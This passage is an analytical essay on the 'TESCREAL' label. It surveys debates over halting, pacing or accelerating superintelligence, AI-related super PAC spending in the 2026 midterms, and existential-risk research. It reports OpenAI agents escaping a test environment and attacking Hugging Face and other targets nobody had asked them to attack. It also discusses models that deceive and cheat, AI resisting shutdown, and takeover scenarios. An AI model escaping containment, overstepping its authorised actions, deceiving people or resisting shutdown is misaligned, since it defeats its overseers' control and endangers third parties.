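Torres counts Yudkowsky, Amodei and Andreessen as TESCREALists. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, Amodei wants companies to approach it more slowly, and Andreessen wants them to develop AI as fast as they can. People who share a worldview can disagree, so this dispute alone doesn't refute the TESCREAL label, but it does limit what we can infer about someone from the label.

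### Stopping

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well in training, rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions, and they cannot tell from those numbers what it is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. A system trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that only coincided with helpfulness during training. If it were far more capable than people, it could take the energy and materials they need to live, even if it bore them no ill will. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they argue that nobody would survive the first serious failure of this kind to learn from it.

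They want an international treaty to supervise large collections of AI chips, with military force as a last resort. Torres objects that Yudkowsky's willingness to strike even a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. Brennan replies that governments have weighed such risks against other dangers since 1945.

A much larger group has backed a looser demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" at least until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signers, along with the conservative commentators Steve Bannon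 and Glenn Beck and the Democratic foreign-policy expert Susan Rice.

The signers don't all mean the same thing by the statement. Russell, who also signed, told reporters that it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took it to mean that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under present conditions. The wording sets a minimum length for the ban but no maximum, so it can be signed both by people who want superintelligence once it is safe and by people who never want it.

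### Slowing down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number of signers at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signers urged the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

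A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration, but reports that after the breach he said development might have to slow to give society time to protect itself.

By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down now. One reason was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, so progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The other was that the agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

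Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the dangers of advanced AI on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models can deceive and cheat well enough for researchers to learn from them, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Under Amodei's plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.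 Amodei still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes careful developers can make the risks very small.

Amodei and the people who want to stop do not see each other as allies. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote in a January essay that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He also suggested that pessimists rely on the hidden assumption that an AI would pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly. A commenter in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, replied that they had argued carefully for this conclusion. Mowshowitz responded to the November proposals in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and that even the safety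 standard it wants others to copy is "woefully inadequate".

### Accelerating

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) argues that AI can solve problems that now kill people, from disease to car crashes. It concludes that slowing AI will cause preventable deaths, for which the people who slow it are responsible. In an essay a few months earlier, Andreessen had called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error because, he argued, a machine has no evolved drive to survive and doesn't want anything. He thought the greatest danger was that China would win the AI race. He also suspected that some companies were calling for regulation to shut out competitors.

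Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the danger doesn't depend on an evolved drive to survive. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards.

The governments with the most power over the race have favored developing AI quickly. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

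People who agree about almost everything else can reach opposite positions because they disagree about probabilities. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived. A ten-year delay would then cost 300 million lives. A catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, so the delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than

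300 million ÷ 8 billion = 3.75 percentage points.

Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is close to certain without a halt, so for him the delay is an easy choice. Andreessen puts the danger near zero, so for him the delay would only mean 300 million deaths. Amodei's 2023 view fits the same calculation, because a pause in which nobody could learn anything would hardly have lowered the risk. The calculation leaves out future generations and posthumans, so neither side needs them to reach its conclusion.

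### Whether machines may replace us

Some AI researchers would accept a future in which machines replaced humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, argues that this is inevitable. He reasons that no single authority decides for humanity, so nobody can stop researchers from eventually working out how intelligence works. He says they won't stop at human-level intelligence, and that over time the most intelligent beings will tend to gain the most resources and power. Sutton thinks we should see such machines as our offspring and be proud of them.

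The first step in his argument is the weakest. Countries have no common government, yet they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and people who want a treaty on AI hope countries can do the same again. Even if superintelligence were inevitable, that would not be a reason for pride, since many things we cannot prevent are bad.

Yudkowsky objects to what the successors would probably care about. In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", he argued that a future shaped by minds that had not inherited human values in detail would contain almost nothing worthwhile. On this view, a galaxy full of machines making something pointless would be a disaster even if they were brilliant. The objection wouldn't apply to digital minds who loved one another and enjoyed their lives.

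Other opponents want humans to stay in charge whatever the machines are like. In March 2026 a coalition that included Bannon, labour unions and religious groups published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. It has 34 principles, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, and the coalition wants a ban on legal personhood for AI systems. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and helped organise the declaration, accused AI companies of a "race to replace" people in their jobs. A permanent ban on legal personhood would be hard to defend if some AI systems turned out to have welfare of their own, which the few safety researchers in Field's survey thought possible.

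People who now want to stop AI companies disagree about what should eventually happen. On that question, Yudkowsky is in one respect closer to Sutton than to Bannon. Under the strictest of Torres's definitions, a TESCREAList believes that we ought to create posthumans. That definition would probably include Yudkowsky and Sutton, but it wouldn't include someone who signed the declaration to keep humanity as it is.

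### Rival money in American elections

The dispute reached American elections through two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and Public First a few months later, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). They disagree mainly over whether national AI rules should override state laws.

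The election spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the fundraising totals from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | One national framework with light regulation | Stricter oversight, with states free to keep their own laws |
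| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million, through its nonprofit arm |
| Largest named donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife ($25 million); Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each in 2025) | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections); Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

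Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its advertisements also often left out AI, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes a strategy of talking about the economy and immigration instead. A spokesman told the newspaper that the group wanted to protect consumers without handing America's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers". Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state contests through its own committees.

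Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden the use of its gift for campaign advertisements, which many newspapers had assumed it would fund, so individuals had to supply the election money. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that several Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter. Other early donors had links to effective altruism and to AI safety circles around San Francisco, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. At least $5.5 million came from donors the network did not name, even though it demands transparency from AI companies.

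The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who had written one of the first state laws on AI safety. He ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him, and Public First's spent $13 million to $15 million supporting him, depending on the source. Bores lost by about four points. Employees of OpenAI objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future's network.

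Nobody in this contest offered voters a halt to development. NDTV Profit calls both networks "unabashed promoters of AI" that rely largely on technology money. The Future of Life Institute ran an $8 million advertising campaign about keeping humans in control, but Leading the Future spent about as much against Bores alone.

### What the disagreement proves

Gebru and Torres call the hope of utopia and the fear of apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", a phrase Jaiswal quotes in summarising their paper. Both depend on the belief that AGI will determine humanity's fate, and Gebru and Torres argue that people who act on either the hope or the fear are doing harm now. The fear can lead people to build AGI, because someone who expects a careless company to destroy the world with it may decide to build it first.

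Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen have a good deal in common. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But Brennan compares these assumptions to the support for liberal democracy that American political parties share. A medieval peasant learning about American politics would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting, in the right to criticise rulers and in equal laws. These shared beliefs are worth pointing out to a newcomer, but nobody could use them to tell how someone will vote. Brennan adds that people can join a debate without accepting all the premises behind it.

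If fear of AGI and hope for it lead to the same actions, most people who become afraid of AGI should end up building it or paying others to. This fits the founders of AI companies well. Amodei writes that his view of the risks ultimately led to the founding of Anthropic, and he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". It also fits Tallinn, who backed both DeepMind and the study of existential risk. But it doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the companies to stop, or most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey.

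Gebru and Torres's comparison also suggests that doomers and accelerationists would unite against people who reject the whole vision. Something like this happened in 2017, when technology executives attended the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar in California. But when about 90 people met in New Orleans in January 2026 to prepare the Pro-Human Declaration, the institute deliberately left the industry out, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. The declaration's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a prominent critic of the large technology companies. The institute, which Gebru and Torres place in the bundle, had allied with outsiders against the companies building AI.

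This alliance doesn't fit Brennan's comparison neatly either. A trade unionist or an evangelical pastor can reject nearly all of Yudkowsky's four assumptions and still want to stop superintelligence. They only have to believe that the companies might build something dangerous. If shared assumptions mattered as much here as they do in American politics, Yudkowsky's natural allies would be people who accept his.

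The AI companies' response to Amodei's September essay gives Gebru and Torres more support. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, all expressed agreement with a plan that would let them all keep building. However, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

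The election spending fits Brennan's comparison better. Two groups with the same purpose would be unlikely to spend more than $20 million fighting over one seat in Manhattan. Business rivalry could account for some of the spending, since OpenAI's president backed one network and Anthropic's chief executive backed the other, but it can't explain why OpenAI's own staff objected to the attack on Bores.

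Gebru and Torres could reply that voters were still choosing between two ways of building AGI. Someone outside the industry might well see it that way. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), for instance, counts OpenAI's side and Anthropic's side as one small group that had given over $180 million to political organisations before the election.

Brennan's comparison also leaves room for this criticism. Liberal democracy is a real ideology that limits what both parties will propose, and a monarchist could fairly object to both. Similarly, someone who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence can object to Andreessen, who wants it now, and to Soares, who wants it eventually. But they can't infer from what the two men have in common that both support what the companies are doing, just as the monarchist couldn't infer that Democrats support a Republican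 president.

According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so would also have to explain how to enforce it against a country that refused. In November 2026, Torres was setting up an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hoped to influence newly elected progressives in Congress. Supporting a halt can't show that someone belongs to the TESCREAL bundle, because Torres, who co-invented the label, and the best-known doomer both want one. It would be more useful to ask each of them what they would want if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

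## Existential-risk research outside effective altruism and rationalism

Scientists and philosophers were writing about human extinction more than thirty years before the first issue of *Extropy*, and many people who study global disasters today have no obvious tie to any of the seven movements. How much this weakens the TESCREAL label depends on whether these people make up most of the field or only a small part of it.

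### Warnings from the nuclear age

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because they feared the consequences of their work. Ten years later Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history that runs only to 2020, places these scientists in the prehistory of existential-risk research. SJ Beard works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Torres later helped coin the acronym TESCREAL.

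Hermann Muller, a geneticist who campaigned for eugenics, signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Beard and Torres also find racial prejudice in two early books on environmental collapse, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*. Eugenic and racist ideas were common among mid-century scientists who thought about humanity's future, so having a eugenicist predecessor doesn't distinguish transhumanists from campaigners against nuclear weapons.

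In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), the philosopher Günther Anders argued that people had become able to make things whose effects they could not imagine. He thought that people could mourn one death, or perhaps ten, but could not feel the death of everyone, and so feared the bomb far less than they should. He also described the shame people feel beside their more perfect machines and attacked attempts to re-engineer the body to keep up with them. He was thus criticising the central aim of transhumanism a year before Huxley's essay popularised the word.

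Hans Jonas gave the long-term future a central place in ethics without relying on sums of well-being. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that our first duty is to ensure that humanity continues to exist, and that we should act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He thought that when experts disagree about whether a technology will end in disaster, we should give the pessimistic forecast more weight. He opposed the genetic redesign of human beings, and he distrusted utopias because their believers will risk what already exists.

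Jonathan Schell came closest to the longtermists' reasoning. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from a "second death", the loss of all future generations. Scientists could not be sure that a nuclear war would cause extinction, but Schell argued that the stakes were infinite and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity. Bostrom later reasoned similarly, multiplying small probabilities by vast numbers of future lives. Schell wanted to protect an ordinary human future, and his argument did not depend on posthumans.

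In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first detailed calculations of a "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight for months. In their model of a large war, temperatures inland fell to between −15 and −25°C. Later models produced less extreme cold, though in some the cooling lasted for years. Sagan was also counting future people before the extropian movement existed. He calculated that about 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity survived on Earth for another ten million years.

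### Famine, heat, eruptions and collapse

Climate scientists are still working on nuclear winter. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues used simulations of the climate after a nuclear war to estimate the effects on crops, fisheries and livestock. They found that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia more than five billion. Jehn and colleagues describe a related model of the world food trade, in which disasters that block sunlight do considerably more damage than disasters that destroy the infrastructure for producing food.

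"Climate Endgame", by Kemp and his co-authors, estimates that two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070 if emissions are high and the population grows rapidly. About 30 million do now. Most of the co-authors came from climate science and neighbouring fields. One was Johan Rockström, director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. According to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), Rockström also contributed to that year's *Global Catastrophic Risks Report*, as did David Obura, who chairs the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. There, Rockström hopes for a stable Earth with "prosperity and equity for all peoples".

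Research on volcanoes used to concentrate on rare super-eruptions. Lara Mani and two colleagues argued in 2021 that smaller eruptions could also cause a global catastrophe if they happened near infrastructure that the whole world uses. They identified seven regions where active volcanoes lie close to shipping lanes, undersea cables or other such infrastructure. The Icelandic eruption of 2010 did more economic damage than the far larger eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991, because its ash drifted across some of Europe's busiest airspace.

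Historians and archaeologists study how earlier societies coped with disaster. John Haldon and colleagues surveyed past famines, wars and pandemics. According to Jehn and colleagues, Haldon's group concluded that societies mostly responded on a small scale, treating symptoms in the interests of elites.

Other researchers study how one failure leads to another. David Manheim argues that the complexity of the modern world is itself a major risk, because highly complex systems tend to be fragile. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of work with research on worst-case outcomes. Its 12 authors include both Kemp, who rejects transhumanism as a basis for the field, and Anders Sandberg, a veteran of the extropian mailing list. Evidently, researchers can agree on how a catastrophe might spread even if they disagree about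 transhumanism.

Physicists have examined whether their own experiments could destroy the Earth. Before a new collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might create a particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. One reassurance was that cosmic rays had been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent showed that, on the most cautious assumptions in an expert review, this evidence could not put the upper limit on the risk below 1 in 36,788. In a world of six billion people, a risk of that size would mean about 163,000 deaths on average. Physicists had other reasons to think the true risk was far smaller, but Kent argued that the safety standard was too low even if future generations counted for nothing. CERN, the Royal Society and a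 British research council supported his work.

### Computer scientists who came to AI risk from their own field

Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control eventually. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. Stuart Russell builds on Wiener's warning in *Human Compatible*. According to the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), an article by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek drew much attention to the danger in April 2014.

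Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped invent the methods behind today's AI and became alarmed late in their careers. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, but he changed his mind partly because digital systems can share what they learn faster than people can. Thousands of copies of one system can each study different data and then pool what they have learned by copying numbers, whereas people have to explain things in words. Bengio turned to safety research after ChatGPT appeared, and he is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In 2024 Russell, Hinton and Bengio, with others, published an article in *Science* estimating that only 1 to 3% of AI publications deal with safety.

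Believing that an AI would resist being switched off is little evidence that someone wants digital people to fill the galaxy. All three men share this worry, which Yudkowsky raised before them, and a critic could say that they took this and other arguments from the rationalists even if they did not join them. But the argument is easy to accept on independent grounds, and Russell illustrates it with an everyday example, a robot sent to fetch coffee.

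Russell's and Bengio's institutions have closer ties to effective altruism and rationalism than their arguments do. Beard and Torres credit effective altruists with helping to found Russell's research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn were among the early donors to LawZero, the organisation Bengio started in 2025.

### The shape of the literature

Jehn and colleagues made the first systematic count of the field's research. Their database search in July 2024 found 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk. They then clustered documents that cite the same works, but roughly half had too little in common with the rest to be included. After removing clusters on unrelated subjects, such as the "existential risk" an illness poses to one person, they had ten clusters with 1,105 documents to review.

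| Cluster | Typical subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, duties to future generations, space settlement |
| Artificial intelligence | Loss of human control, military uses, the ethics of digital minds |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, security, solar geoengineering |
| Governance | International institutions, rules for geoengineering |
| Pandemics | COVID-19, diseases that spread from animals, public attitudes to risk |
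| Transhumanism | Moral enhancement, longer lives, genetic engineering |
| Global resilience and food security | Volcanic eruptions, emergency foods, island refuges |
| Risk management and mitigation | Chains of disasters, supply chains |
| Reasoning and risk | Cognitive biases, judging events that have never happened |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology and its possible misuse |

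Transhumanism has its own cluster, which Jehn and colleagues attribute partly to the direct ties between the movement and early researchers such as Bostrom. Some papers in the cluster argue that enhancement would make us safer. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, for instance, want to make people more moral by biological means, if that ever becomes possible. But Karim Jebari argues that much longer lives could raise the risk of catastrophe by increasing the population. Even within this cluster, authors disagree about whether a standard transhumanist goal would make us safer.

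Bostrom may still have influenced the other nine clusters, even though they are separate. Jehn and colleagues' method gives a shared reference less weight the more documents cite it. If 200 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, it adds only 1/200 to the link between any two of them, while a study of rice yields cited by just two documents adds 1/2 to theirs. The clusters therefore show which specialised research people draw on, and references that everyone shares barely affect them. Jehn and colleagues note that most branches of the field link back to the foundational texts, probably because they cite them for definitions.

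Existential-risk research grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Foundations and Governance were the most common subjects before 2010, but authors have since divided their work more evenly among subjects. AI still accounts for about a quarter of each year's output, and climate change for slightly less. By contrast, 69% of the mentions of existential threats that Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found in the United Nations digital library concerned nuclear war.

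The review has no cluster for nuclear war, even though researchers have studied it since 1945. Most of them do not cite the existential-risk literature or use its vocabulary, so the search missed their work, including Xia and Robock's study of famine. It also found very little on asteroids or ecosystem collapse, which scientists have studied for decades. The search used terms that Bostrom introduced or helped make prominent, so it would naturally find a field in which he is important.

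The search also missed many AI safety researchers who publish on websites such as the Alignment Forum instead of in journals. Many of them have close ties to rationalism. Jehn and colleagues do not say which omission is larger. They mention that the field overlaps with effective altruism but give no figure for the share of researchers who are longtermists or work at effective altruist institutions.

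### How dominant the longtermist approach is

Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute and Kemp at its Cambridge counterpart when they released *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, so both were well placed to judge the field. They rejected the techno-utopian approach, with its transhumanism and strong longtermism, which is evidence that the TESCREAL label doesn't describe all existential-risk researchers. But they also described that approach as "by far most influential" and could find no coherent alternative, which is evidence that the label describes much of the field.

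Cremer and Kemp support the claim about influence mainly with citations and well-known books. By May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper proposing a different framework had 24. These totals exaggerate the gap because the older papers had far longer to collect citations. Over a combined 27 years, Bostrom's papers averaged about 39 citations per paper per year, compared with about eight for the 2018 paper. That is a ratio of about five to one, rather than 44 to one. Some people also cite Bostrom to disagree with him, as Cremer and Kemp did.

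*Democratising Risk* calls the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model that real examples match only in part. It compares the approach to capitalism, a word that applies to many countries despite their differences. It also grants that not every publication that draws on the approach supports all of it. An ideal type can describe the main ideas of a literature, but it can't show how many researchers believe them. Torres's 2026 definition presents a similar description as a statement of what the whole movement wants.

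Beard and Torres estimated that "a large portion — maybe a significant majority" of scholars in the field were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. They had no survey to support this, though both knew the field well. If they were right, existential-risk research overlapped very heavily with two of the seven movements in 2020.

"Ripples on the Great Sea of Life", a history of existential-risk studies by SJ Beard and Émile Torres, divides the research into three "waves" and describes only the first as explicitly transhumanist. The second came from effective altruism and had no prior commitment to transhumanism. Researchers in the third study how whole systems fail, and a growing number of them reject the aim of maximising future value. One is Karin Kuhlemann, who thinks the field neglects slow, "unsexy" dangers such as soil erosion and fresh-water shortages. She argues that an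 existential catastrophe would be bad because of the harm to "living, breathing human beings". Torres's later definition of existential risk as a threat to a posthuman utopia fits the first wave much better than the other two.

Individual scholars have moved between the waves, and the later waves did not replace the first, so this history doesn't show how many people hold each view. The 2024 reprint of Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* says that the old approach "currently" dominates the field, while the publisher's abstract says that it has done so "historically". The spread of research into new subjects since 2010 fits "historically" better, although researchers can take up new subjects without changing their values.

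Cremer and Kemp's strongest argument for a wider influence is that researchers can absorb values from a definition without noticing. Ord leaves humanity's "potential" undefined, yet he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares most about equality or virtue might not see why that would be a catastrophe. A researcher who borrows his definition could therefore treat technological progress as essential to a good future without realizing it.

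This is a good objection to some research on collapse, where people must decide which losses matter. It is a much weaker objection to research on extinction, because, as Cremer and Kemp agree, people with very different values want to prevent extinction. The number of people who would starve after a nuclear war also does not depend on how anyone defines humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp want the field to study such questions separately, so that scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophe without first agreeing on an ideal future.

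### Whether outsiders are marginal

A defender of the label could say that climate modellers and historians of collapse are not existential-risk researchers. About three billion people survive in Xia and Robock's worst case, and a blocked shipping lane would not end humanity. If we count only people who study extinction or permanent collapse and describe their work in those terms, longtermists are probably a much larger share of the field, and may be the majority that Beard and Torres suspected.

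But the narrower definition creates two problems for Torres. It excludes much of the work on famine, volcanoes and climate change done at the field's own institutes. It also makes the result partly circular, because people who find Bostrom's ideas useful are the most likely to adopt his term. If we define the field by its subject instead, it includes anyone who investigates whether a nuclear war could end civilisation, such as Turco and Sagan, who were doing so in 1983, before Bostrom introduced the term.

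Another reply is that many outsiders take money from the same donors as effective altruists. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given more than $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, not all of it about existential risk. Open Philanthropy also helped to pay for the 2022 famine study. However, Robock had published on nuclear winter in 1984, before Open Philanthropy existed, so its funding can't have prompted his concern.

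Funding could still discourage people from saying what they think. Cremer and Kemp said that senior scholars had privately warned them that criticising leading effective altruists might lose people grants, and that some had tried to stop the paper. They did not know whether the fears were justified. MacAskill replied by offering to help critics find funding. Published papers don't show how many critical ones went unwritten, so a lack of open dissent is weak evidence of agreement.

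Some researchers dissent openly, sometimes in work funded by the donors. Open Philanthropy funded a review by Jehn and colleagues, including Kemp. They recommend more research on subjects other than AI and describe the usual definition of existential risk as "ideologically idiosyncratic".

Donors can also shape a field without changing anyone's mind, by choosing whom to fund. Of the $332 million that Cremer and Kemp list under those three headings, 59% went to AI. If a longtermist foundation funds ten computer scientists who worry about AI for the sake of their children, and turns down ten ecologists, the field will study what longtermists want studied, even if none of the researchers is a longtermist.

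## Billionaires and AI company leaders compared with researchers

The claim that TESCREAL beliefs drive people's actions is most plausible for those who fund or run AI companies. They have had the money to act on their hopes, which they have described in essays, interviews and private messages that lawsuits later made public. Nine of them come up repeatedly in arguments about the label: Musk, Thiel, Andreessen, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. All nine think AI matters enormously, but they agree on little else.

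### Musk and the bootloader

In August 2022 Musk recommended MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on Twitter as "a close match for my philosophy". His views match the book's only loosely, though critics often cite the recommendation as proof that longtermism guides him. Musk wants to settle Mars as soon as possible, while MacAskill sees reasons to delay settling space. In 2025 Musk also helped dismantle the main US foreign aid agency, and GiveWell made emergency grants to replace some of the lost health funding.

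There is better evidence for Musk's transhumanism. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports his view that humans must merge with machines to overcome the threat from AI, and in 2016 he co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. He has also said that an AI should optimise for "the future light cone of neurotransmitter tonnage", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion*. The future light cone is the part of the universe that a signal sent now could reach, so he seems to mean total brain activity in the reachable future. That resembles total utilitarianism, except that it values brain activity whether the brain is happy or miserable.

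At Davos in January 2026, Musk justified his companies on the grounds that humans may be the only intelligent life in the universe (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*). Ord gives the same possibility as one of his reasons for preventing extinction. Someone could accept this possibility without wanting anyone to build a superintelligence.

Musk's best-known image for humanity's role is the bootloader, a small program that starts a computer's operating system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains that a bootloader's work is then done, though it isn't necessarily deleted. In 2014 Musk hoped that humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence, but by April 2025 he thought it increasingly likely that they were. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026),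 he went further in October 2026 and suggested that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could count as success for humanity, though he still had concerns about safety.

Two months later, Musk sounded more protective of people. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview from 1 December, he says that humans may be a bootloader but that he is on humanity's team, and he hopes that a superintelligence would look after people. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), a Romanian report of the same interview, quotes his wish for a future in which humanity and AI both develop.

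Musk has expected machines to far surpass humans for more than a decade, but what he wants to happen has changed repeatedly. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Musk didn't seem very concerned about whether humans survived, as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz is a rationalist, and so belongs to one of the TESCREAL movements, but he was objecting to an attitude that Torres attributes to all of them.

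### Thiel and Andreessen

Thiel once supported several of the movements. He gave more than a million dollars to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, paid for research on ageing, signed up for cryonics and gave the keynote at an effective altruist summit in 2013. He has since turned against much of what he funded. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he argued that the Antichrist would come to power by promising to protect people from catastrophes such as nuclear war and runaway AI. According to recordings that newspapers obtained, he named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of the kind of person the Antichrist would be.

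Thiel had been a Christian all along, so his "Christian turn" was a change in what he emphasised in public. Mother Jones (2026) places him among religious investors who present technological progress as a moral duty. He kept supporting transhumanism after he gave up effective altruism. In a *New York Times* interview in June 2025, he said the Christian objection to transhumanism was that it didn't go far enough, because it changed the body but not the soul. When the interviewer asked whether he wanted the human race to endure, he hesitated for some time before saying yes.

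The introduction to Torres's article *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* names Thiel and Musk as adherents of a worldview that welcomes the replacement of humans by digital posthumans. Thiel's hesitation gives this some support. But Thiel thinks existential-risk researchers could be preparing the way for the Antichrist, so his views are a very poor guide to theirs.

Andreessen seems never to have belonged to effective altruism. His 2023 manifesto treats "existential risk" as an enemy slogan and lists Kurzweil, Nick Land and the founders of effective accelerationism among its "patron saints". He wants the human population to grow to 50 billion or more and to settle other planets. He also denies being a utopian.

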